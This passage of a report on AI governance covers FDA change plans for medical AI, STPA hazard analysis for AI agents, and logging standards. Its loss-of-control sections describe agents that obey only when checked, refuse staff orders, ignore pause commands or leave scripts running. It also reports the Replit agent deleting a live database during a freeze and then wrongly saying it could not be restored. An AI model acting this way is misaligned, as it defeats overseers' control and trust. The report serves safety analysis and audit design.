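| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | More smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube X-ray analysis | Better detection, more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
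| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In FDA's example, the collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the approved one but still needs a submission, because FDA never reviewed the new use or the method for testing it. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, and FDA can seek to seize a device if its manufacturer departs from the plan.

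The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Under Article 43(4), a provider does not need a new conformity assessment for changes it defined in the original one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

### An invented example and a real one

Suppose the maker of the sepsis program wants to cut false alarms by retraining it on data from more hospitals. The maker's locked test set contains 400 patients with sepsis and 3,600 without it, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The original version detects sepsis in 320 of the 400 and raises false alarms for 540 of the 3,600.

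The plan requires fewer false alarms and limits the loss of sensitivity to 5 percentage points, even after allowing for chance. If the new version detects $g$ patients whom the old one missed, and misses $l$ whom the old one detected, then the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change, with $n = 400$, is approximately

$$\frac{g-l}{n} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{g+l-(g-l)^2/n}}{n}$$

The first update reduces false alarms from 540 to 432, and the second to 360. Their effects on sensitivity are as follows:

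| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Change in points | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update against original | 14 | 18 | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Second update against original | 16 | 28 | −3.0 | −6.2 |
| Second update against first | 14 | 22 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

The first update passes and goes into use. The second fails because, although its measured loss against the original model is only 3 points, the test cannot rule out a loss of more than 5. It would have narrowly passed if compared only with the first update. FDA also wants a comparison with the original because otherwise a model could lose a few points with every release and never fail a test. The manufacturer may retrain and try again, but it cannot relax the limit to 7 points without going back to FDA.

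An update that passes the test can still fail in use. Suppose the plan also says that nurses will review a sample of records each month, including those of patients who triggered no alarm. The maker must restore the original version at any hospital where the update detects fewer than 70 of 100 confirmed cases. One hospital changes its laboratory system, so results arrive later. The update relies on those results more than the original did, and it detects only 62 of 100 cases. The maker runs the hospital's stored data through the original, finds that it would have detected 77, and switches back. If the original had done just as badly, switching back would not have helped, and the hospital would have needed to turn the alarm off. FDA's guidance lists a rollback plan only as a question for manufacturers to consider, which seems too weak for a device like this.

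One real update of this kind is the second version of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans. The new version also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the manufacturer's staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears) rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan required the update to meet the targets set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, even after allowing for chance. It did not require an improvement, and both increases were small enough to be chance.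 The original version still handles patients who have no lung-capacity measurement.

A 10-point margin is generous when the starting figure is 41%, because it is nearly a quarter of that figure. The scans also came from collections that ended in 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer scanners. How strict a plan is depends on the limits the manufacturer proposes and FDA accepts.

### How well do medical AI devices perform in use?

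The best-known failure is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 admissions to their hospital. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all patients, a result cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). Since about 7% of the admissions involved sepsis, only about one alert in eight was right. Epic's own tests had given much better figures. FDA had not reviewed the model, so the result is not evidence about authorised devices, and Epic has since overhauled it. But the result does show why a manufacturer should test a model at hospitals other than those that supplied its training data.

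Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registries and publications for all 1,357 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices on the market by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only 3 of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Their method could miss trials that FDA's summaries do not mention, and FDA also holds monitoring data that it does not publish. Still, the gap between 34 and 1,357 is too large for missed trials to explain most of it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Of these summaries, 368 described a study, and 6 of those studies were randomised trials. The median sample was 300.

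Recalls are rougher evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite figures from Lee and colleagues, who linked 6% of 950 devices to recalls. Nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that better testing beforehand might have caught the faults. But recall figures include only the faults that somebody noticed, so a model that misses one more patient in twenty may never appear in them.

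Few manufacturers have adopted change plans so far. Almarie and colleagues read FDA's public summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that most manufacturers did not use them from 2023 to 2025. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, from the consultancy Innolitics, reports twelve authorisations that referred to a plan in the second quarter of 2026. These counts don't show whether patients do better when a device has a plan.

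### Generative AI and monitoring after release

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments on devices that generate text, images or other content. It is not guidance, and formal policy could be months or years away. FDA would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this grading with ISO 14971, because less supervision makes an error more likely to lead to harm.

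A medical chatbot can receive any question and give countless answers, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas of testing, including recognising emergencies, staying within the approved scope and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Evidence from clinical settings would follow, for example from "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on real cases while staff cannot see its output. The riskiest devices might need a full prospective study.

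The most important proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before release tests one version at one moment, whereas monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted.

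That is true, but patients are exposed to those failures until someone finds them. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month would take 50 months on average to find the first case, and by then the device would have given dangerous advice about 500 times. Monitoring works much better for frequent errors, or where the manufacturer can pick out the risky conversations for review. Lenz adds that FDA has long said it could accept such an exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to in practice. By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

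### Can the plan be extended to general-purpose models?

The sepsis plan works because the program has one stated use, doctors can eventually establish who had sepsis, and a test on 400 patients puts a limit on how much an update has changed the program's performance. A general-purpose language model has none of these advantages. Its developer cannot list everything people will use it for, and many of the tasks have no agreed right answer. An update that improves its programming may also change how it responds to someone in distress. Even if 1,000 tasks did have right answers, testing each as precisely as sepsis would take about 400,000 cases, and the results would not show how the model performs on any other task.

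FDA avoids part of the problem by evaluating the finished device rather than the underlying model. A company that builds a sepsis assistant on someone else's language model can state what the assistant is for, measure its results and write a plan for it. But the supplier may change the model at any time. FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such changes, and has suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. It is safer for the manufacturer to insist on a fixed version and test any replacement as a change to its own device. IEC 62304's rules on software of unknown provenance support this approach, although a language model rarely comes with a usable list of known faults.

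FDA compares models to doctors in an attempt to assess them without a complete list of their uses. Examiners don't test doctors on every possible case, but they know from long experience what a doctor who passes can be trusted to do. A model that passes the same examination may fail on cases that no doctor would find hard. Agents make the problem worse because their actions can have effects well beyond the conversation, and FDA has so far proposed no separate framework for them.

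Developers of general-purpose models could still adopt parts of a change plan. Before training an update, they could set limits on how much performance may deteriorate. They could then compare each version with an early one as well as the previous one, and report publicly which updates failed. If they run the model on their own servers, they could also keep the previous version ready to restore. They cannot roll back copies of a model whose weights others have downloaded.

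## How can the routes to losing control be worked out in advance?

A standard can only guard against hazards that someone has identified. Manufacturers in aviation and medicine must list the ways a product could cause harm, but a list can easily omit the accident that later happens. Engineers using older methods to compile the list look for parts that could fail. With a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for ways people and machines could lose control of a process even if every part works. Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents.

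### Accidents without a broken part

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each component in turn, ask how it could fail and trace the consequences. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each part fails, and the failures are independent, they can calculate how often the accident should occur. The aviation estimate that two independent sensors fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours is this calculation for a very small fault tree.

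Such a calculation misses accidents in which every component worked as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement set off the sensors meant to detect touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. In Washington State, rental cars brought a ferry system to a standstill because their anti-theft devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does.

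Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a general account of such accidents. It treats safety as enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the controls do not enforce a constraint. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. A pilot's process model is a belief, while the lander's was a stored value that wrongly indicated a landing. Broken parts can still cause accidents, but so can bad requirements, late feedback and conflicting commands. A controller can be a program, an engineer or a regulator, so one analysis can cover both an AI agent and the company around it.

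### STPA on an agent with server access

STPA uses this model to examine a design before an accident. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that maintains its servers. At night the agent installs updates, moves databases and deletes old files. An engineer on duty assigns its tasks and can pause it.

The analysis starts with the losses that the shop wants to avoid. Say that these are a leak of customers' personal data (L1), the permanent loss of order records (L2) and the loss of staff control over the servers (L3). Hazards come next. Most safety standards use that word for any potential source of harm, but in STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A crash of the monitoring program is therefore a possible cause of a hazard and does not belong on the list. Three hazards for the shop, adapted from a longer list by Carlucci,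 Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, are:

- H1: The agent has permissions that its current task does not require (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: The agent can make irreversible changes faster than staff can detect and stop them (L2, L3).
- H3: Staff cannot shut the agent down or restore the servers (L2, L3).

The second step is to map the control structure, which shows who can command what, and what each controller learns in return.

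| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Engineer, agent | Grant permissions, set rules | Incident reports |
| Engineer on duty | Agent | Assign tasks, pause | Alerts, activity log |
| Agent | Servers | Install, move, delete | Results of its commands |

The map often reveals gaps. For example, the shop's security team grants permissions but never learns which ones the agent still uses, so it has little reason to withdraw any. The map also shows that the engineer can send a pause command, without assuming that the agent will comply. STPA therefore covers an agent that receives a stop instruction and carries on, a case that the ISO/IEC definition of "out of control" does not clearly include.

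In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| How the command is unsafe | Engineer pauses the agent | Agent deletes files |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No pause while the agent is deleting records the shop needs | Customer data stays on the servers after its retention period |
| Given | A pause halfway through moving a database leaves no complete copy | The agent deletes the only copy of the order records |
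| Too early, too late or out of order | The pause comes after the last backup has gone | The agent deletes the old database before checking the new one |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The engineer ends the pause before finding the cause | Does not apply, since a deletion has no duration |

Each entry needs a context, because pausing the agent is unsafe only in some situations. The analyst also assumes the worst case, and must keep an entry even if a safeguard should catch the problem. Keeping data too long matches none of the three hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise treating this as a sign of a missing hazard, so the shop should add a fourth.

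Fourth, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could have no effect. Take the pause that does not stop the deletions in time:

- The engineer sees the alert but has to wait for a manager's approval.
- The alert is in a queue behind 300 routine ones.
- The engineer pauses the wrong copy of the agent.
- The agent stops, but a clean-up script that it started earlier keeps running.

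A search for broken components could miss all four.

The analyst then turns the hazards and unsafe commands into safety constraints. For H2, Carlucci and colleagues require detection and intervention to be faster than the system's own safety-relevant actions. If the system gets ahead of its overseers, something must slow it down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. An auditor cannot check "faster" without times and a test. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast scans, notes that analysts can write the resulting requirements in testable form. For the shop, three of them might read:

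1. A deletion of a database or backup takes effect 30 minutes after the agent requests it, and a pause cancels every deletion still waiting. The auditor requests 20 deletions on a test server, pauses the agent at random moments within the half hour, and checks that all the files survive.
2. A pause stops every process that the agent has started, on every server, within 10 seconds and without the agent's cooperation. The auditor has the agent start background scripts, pauses it, and lists what is still running.
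3. Each permission expires when the task that required it ends, and after eight hours at the latest. The auditor compares the permission records with the task records for 50 tasks chosen at random.

The figures are illustrative. The shop would have to derive the 30 minutes from how long its engineers take to notice, decide and act. The second constraint also makes one entry in the table more likely, because a fast, forced stop can interrupt a database move. So the shop also needs a rule that the agent keeps the old copy until someone has checked the new one. Analysts often have to repeat the steps in this way.

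### Two applications to loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues studied coding agents inside a generic AI company, whose controls they pieced together from public documents. Their STPA had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They examined seven commands, then had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios. They checked the scenarios, and a second instance of the model then grouped them into 35 types.

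Many of the types involve delay. Public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring that takes place after an agent's session ends, and OpenAI reports a review delay of about 30 minutes. By then the company may already have merged the agent's code, so a command to shut down the agent can come too late even if it works.

The same researchers used two related methods. One treats companies' published safety frameworks, together with the relevant laws, as a description of a control system and looks for missing pieces. They found an officer with authority to allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict one. The other method asks how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a loss of control. It produced four patterns:

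- Under the same pressure for speed, staff gradually loosen all the safeguards together.
- A new model arrives while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests become the yardstick by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and check the code less independently.

These findings concern published documents and plausible mechanisms. A company may have given someone the authority to pause a model without saying so publicly, and the researchers had no operational data to confirm the four patterns. It is still useful to know that the documents don't identify anyone with this authority, because a regulator could ask the company who has it.

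Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wanted to give other analysts a set of prompts. They took the simplest control loop, in which a person oversees a process that contains an AI system, and asked how an advanced AI could undermine each part of it. The person may react too slowly, or the organisation may depend on the system too much to switch it off. The person may misunderstand the system because it has goals or abilities that testing did not reveal. The system may also disregard commands or send misleading information.

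They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent searches chat messages for bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent can predict which of its decisions staff will check, and follows its instructions only in those cases. In another, staff order it to flag every message containing a certain word. The agent doesn't comply because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff, who then increase the danger by forcing the change through. A constraint that only requires the agent to obey would miss this second case.

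Barrett and colleagues report that the prompts were straightforward to use, but they had written both the prompts and the test case, and they did not compare the results with another method's. They also left out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, and people who deliberately subvert the controls. These omissions include some of the most worrying routes to losing control.

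### What counts as a loss of control?

There is no agreed definition of losing control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. If the shop's agent ignored an instruction to pause, deleted a week of orders, and ran for an hour until an engineer cut the power, that would be a loss of control under the bill and arguably under the Code, but not under the Report.

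Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked to other industries for a common meaning of "loss of control" and found none. In cybersecurity the term can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the car industry it can mean a skid. They instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

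They arrived at these degrees by charting 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a stand-in for severity, with arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and they do not claim the boundaries are exact. The line between a deviation and the bounded degree follows a threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.

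The scheme helps a government decide how seriously to take an incident, but it is less useful to someone writing a standard because it sorts events by their outcome. The shop's lost orders would be a deviation, while the same fault in a power company's agent could black out a region. Carlucci and colleagues offer a better starting point. They say control over an AI company's internal agents is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. An auditor can test each of those four abilities before anything goes wrong.

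### The draft European standard

In the EU, the main document on this subject is *AI Risk Management*, a draft standard numbered prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC wrote it to support the AI Act and put it out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for March 2027. Until the Commission cites a final version in the Official Journal, following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The draft follows roughly the same sequence as ISO 14971, the medical standard, from intended purpose and foreseeable misuse through hazards and controls to monitoring after release. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the body that develops a system or puts it on the market. For each hazard, the provider has to identify the scenarios in which it could lead to harm, and a method such as STPA could help with this. A separate chapter covers testing, including tests in real-world conditions.

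Unlike the medical definition, its definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights such as privacy. Damage to property counts only if it could affect people's health, safety or rights. A leak of the shop's customer data would count as harm, but lost revenue alone would not.

Like ISO 14971, the draft sets no acceptable levels of risk, which leaves the most important decision to the provider. It requires objective criteria and defines acceptable risk as what is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider must then turn those values into a limit. Some freedom is unavoidable in a standard that covers everything from exam marking to medical devices, but an auditor who only compares a company's results with the company's own criteria cannot tell the public much about how safe the system is. Standards for particular uses could set firmer limits,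 and the draft acknowledges that other standards or regulations may require specific methods.

### How well does the approach hold up?

Analysts can miss hazards. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe command provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook unsafe commands within them. Barrett and colleagues accept that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a full list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same material. The analysis also takes skill. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked people involved in public-sector algorithms only to help map the system, because the full analysis was so complex.

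Defenders of STPA reply that its structure exposes omissions. A reviewer can see an empty cell in a table but can't tell which ideas a workshop missed. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Leveson and Thomas also state that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, because Leveson and Thomas developed the method and cite presentations at workshops devoted to it.

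*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites some evidence from industry. In a pilot at Google, two engineers spent five months, part-time, analysing the reliability of a service. Finding the defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a judgement in hindsight about reliability, but the analysis took little effort. Mylius also found that leading AI companies described workshops and expert discussions in their safety frameworks, but no systematic method for identifying hazards, so STPA could improve on current practice even if it is incomplete.

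General-purpose models are harder to analyze. The shop can draw its control structure because it knows its staff, its servers and the agent's tasks. A developer whose customers can connect its model to any tool doesn't know the equivalent details. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that even for narrower systems trained by trial and error, analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps, which fit engineered components more naturally. Mylius answers that analysts should apply STPA to the system around the model. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to each company that uses the model, and these companies often know little about how it was trained. The developer also can't include in its analysis the controls of someone who has downloaded the weights.

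Barrett and colleagues reply more boldly that if analysts cannot find any control structure that would work, they have learned that the system is uncontrollable and that nobody should build it. For this to affect what gets released, a standard would have to treat an analysis that cannot be completed as a reason to withhold approval. Otherwise a developer could record the gap and release the system anyway.

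STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength, because software errors and human decisions do not occur at random, as failures of worn parts roughly do. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues add that no one can estimate a rate for catastrophic loss of control because none has happened yet, and that figures based on public information would look more precise than they are.

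These are good reasons to distrust a number, but a company with 250 scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they lead to, which accounts for severity but not likelihood. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions to the method and lists "risk priority number" among its keywords, so some practitioners evidently want more than the basic method provides.

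Providers in the EU will also have to estimate probabilities, because prEN 18228 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They can use STPA to find the scenarios, but they will need tests and incident records for the estimates. The shop could count how often its agent tried to delete a needed file in its last 10,000 tasks. If a kind of failure has never occurred, such a count will be zero, which is weak evidence about how likely a rare disaster is.

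## What should an AI system have to record?

A company needs a record of what an agent did to count how often it has tried to delete a needed file, and anyone trying to explain an accident needs one too. The best-known precedent is the flight recorder in aviation. From December 2027, EU law will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs (automatic records of events). Committees are drafting two standards on what those logs should contain.

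### Flight recorders and independent investigation

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude, engine power and the positions of the controls. American rules require recent airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, alarms and background noise. Manufacturers usually put both recorders near the tail, which tends to be less damaged in a crash, and seal the memory in an insulated metal case. The case has to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under 6,000 metres of water.

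Divers recovered the data recorder from the first 737 MAX crash within three days. It held data from the aircraft's last 19 flights. Investigators could see that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the automatic nose-down commands kept repeating. They could also see that another crew had faced the same fault the evening before and landed safely.

The recordings would be much less useful if only Boeing or the airline could read them. An annex to the international convention on civil aviation requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open an investigation. The investigators must be independent, work only to prevent further accidents, and publish a final report, within a year if possible. The manufacturer sends advisers because it knows the design best, but it does not run the inquiry. Even this system did not prevent the second MAX crash. Boeing sent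 airlines a warning eight days after the first crash, but the fleet kept flying for another four months.

A recorder also has to keep its data long enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 just after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event. Congress has since required voice recorders to keep 25 hours.

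### Recorders for robots, cars and AI systems

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record the system's sensor data and internal state. They and two colleagues published a draft specification of such a recorder for social robots in 2022. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, combined audit trails for highly automated systems with outside auditors to read them, which is closer to how aviation works.

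A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already requires cars with these systems to carry a device that records when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. Those few entries can establish whether the person or the car was driving.

Regulators can write one list of measurements for all airliners because every airliner has an airspeed and an altitude. A recruitment program and a surgical robot have no such measurements in common, and the EU's lawmakers mostly let the provider choose what to record.

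### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially since its approval. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and help the deployer, the organisation using it, monitor its operation. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

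The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An inspector can check a log against that list without knowing much about the technology. For all other systems, the provider has to work out which events are "relevant".

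Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar six-month minimum, as the appliedAI Institute explains. Probably none of these duties would apply to the online shop's server agent, because maintaining a shop's servers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They might apply if the same agent were used in a power company's control room.

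### The two draft standards

The missing detail is supposed to come from CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN opened it for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, such as a new sensor reading, a drop in accuracy or a change in security status. An expected change that fails to occur is also an event. For example, if a backup program normally confirms each backup but sends nothing one night, the missing confirmation is an event.

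By that definition almost everything is an event, so the provider has to choose which ones to record. It starts from the hazardous situations in its risk analysis and uses a table to look up the extra record-keeping requirements for situations with those characteristics. If the harm would be irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose a program for reading breast scans misses a tumour, and the patient finds out two years later. If the logs were kept for only six months, nobody could establish which version processed the scan or what score it gave. The rule improves on the legal minimum, though providers will have to estimate how long each kind of harm takes to be discovered.

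The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs, and one on continually reassessing which events to log. The introduction to the companion draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that reassessment is needed because developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running, and what matters can change with users' needs, operating conditions and the other AI systems it interacts with.

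Choosing events by risk means that a hazard the provider overlooked may leave no entry in the log. A flight recorder avoids this problem because it stores altitude whether or not anyone expects altitude to matter. Requiring a fixed minimum record for every agent, covering at least its instructions, actions and version changes, would reduce the problem. For traceability, the draft requires only that the logs let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, a test that MCAS would have passed in both crashes.

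ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the general technical requirements, while prEN 18229-1 refers to them and connects them to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid writing the same standard twice. Only prEN 18229-1, the European document, would contain the annex that leads to a presumption of conformity.

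Under ISO/IEC 24970, three kinds of event trigger a log entry: ordinary operation, including errors and users' requests; automated monitoring, which may detect an attack or a drift in the model's behaviour; and interventions by people. The provider must justify its choice of events in the technical documentation and specify what the system does if the log fills up. Many requirements are conditional. For example, the requirement that related entries can be connected applies only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

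The original proposal, described in the British standards body BSI's notice *AI system logging*, was to specify exact log formats that software could read. In October 2024, the committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), changed the scope to "common capabilities" with requirements and guidance, and the draft now includes a data structure only as an example. Two companies could therefore both comply and still produce logs that no single program can analyse together.

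ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists it as a project, and there is no sign of publication. The European draft may change less than its commenters hope, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI drafts to skip the final vote after a positive consultation. If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

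### An agent deletes a database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. It then wrongly told the customer that he could not restore the data. Anyone investigating such an event needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account.

Suppose the same thing happens at the online shop. At 01:58 the engineer on duty tells the agent to move the order database to a new server and "remove what is no longer needed". At 02:14 the agent deletes the old database, although the copy on the new server is incomplete. A good log would contain the following:

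| Field | What it shows here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | A new version, installed the day before | Had the shop tested this version? |
| Instructions | The engineer's request, and a standing rule to keep the old copy until someone has checked the new one | Did anyone order or forbid the deletion? |
| Material the agent read | A message from the copying program: "finished with warnings" | What did the agent have to go on? |
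| Tool calls and results | The exact delete command, its target, its time and the server's reply | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Permissions | Full access to all databases, granted three weeks earlier for another job | Why could it do this? |
| Approvals | A request to the engineer, which the system approved by itself after ten minutes without a reply | Did a person agree, and to what? |
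| Interventions | A pause command at 02:16 | Could anyone have stopped it in time? |

An investigator who had only the tool calls would conclude that the agent made a mistake, and might recommend a better model. The permissions show that the security team never withdrew access that the agent no longer needed. The approvals show that silence counted as consent, a rule that would let the next model make the same mistake. The shop can correct both faults without understanding the network's weights.

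ISO/IEC's general description of a log entry allows for all of this. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, a severity and a "payload" with the content. But the description does not mention permissions or approvals, so a provider could easily leave them out.

According to the Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance*, written for ordinary computer security, logs must be enough to establish what happened and who or what caused it. If the shop's agent deletes the database through the engineer's account, the log will show that the engineer did it. The agent should therefore have its own identity, and each entry should also name the person or program that assigned the task. Logs should also record the AI system's setting, data and components, because its behaviour depends closely on them, as Carnegie Mellon University (2026) noted in slides for a workshop on AI incidents.

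### Why good logs are hard to keep

**Volume and cost.** Suppose that each task takes 200 steps and that every step adds 1,000 tokens to the text the agent works from. If the shop saves the whole text at every step, it stores

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 20.1 \text{ million tokens,}$$

or roughly 80 megabytes per task. If it saves only what is new, it needs 0.8 megabytes and can rebuild the rest, provided that it also records any occasion when the agent shortens its earlier text to save space. The network's internal numbers are another matter. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes for every token, which makes 260 gigabytes for the same task. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not recording an agent's text and actions, but a good reason not to store every activation.

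**Privacy.** A log of everything the agent reads will contain customers' names, addresses and orders, which could be stolen. ISO/IEC's draft provides for removing or altering details that identify people. The shop could replace each name with a code, so that an investigator can follow a customer's order through the log without learning whose it is. However, some laws call for keeping more records. The Swiss data protection rules cited by the FDPIC, the federal data protection commissioner, require certain logs of personal data processing to be kept for at least a year, separately from the system that processes the data.

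Logs can reveal trade secrets, such as a provider's hidden instructions to its model and a deployer's business methods, so both have reason to limit what outsiders see. Giving investigators confidential access is a reasonable compromise. Blacking out the instructions would remove one of the most useful items in the table.

**Tampering.** An agent that administers servers may be able to delete the log of what it did. It could do so without meaning to hide anything, since old log files look much like other files that take up space. A draft standard for network-management software from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires that the process be unable to overwrite its own log output. Another revision of the draft puts the storage outside the system's deployment. For the shop, this means the program that passes the agent's commands to the servers should write the log, and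 the agent should have no access to the log.

Engineers can also make changes detectable with a hash function $H$, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and gives a completely different code if one letter changes. The logging program computes a code for each entry $e_k$ from that entry and the previous code:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

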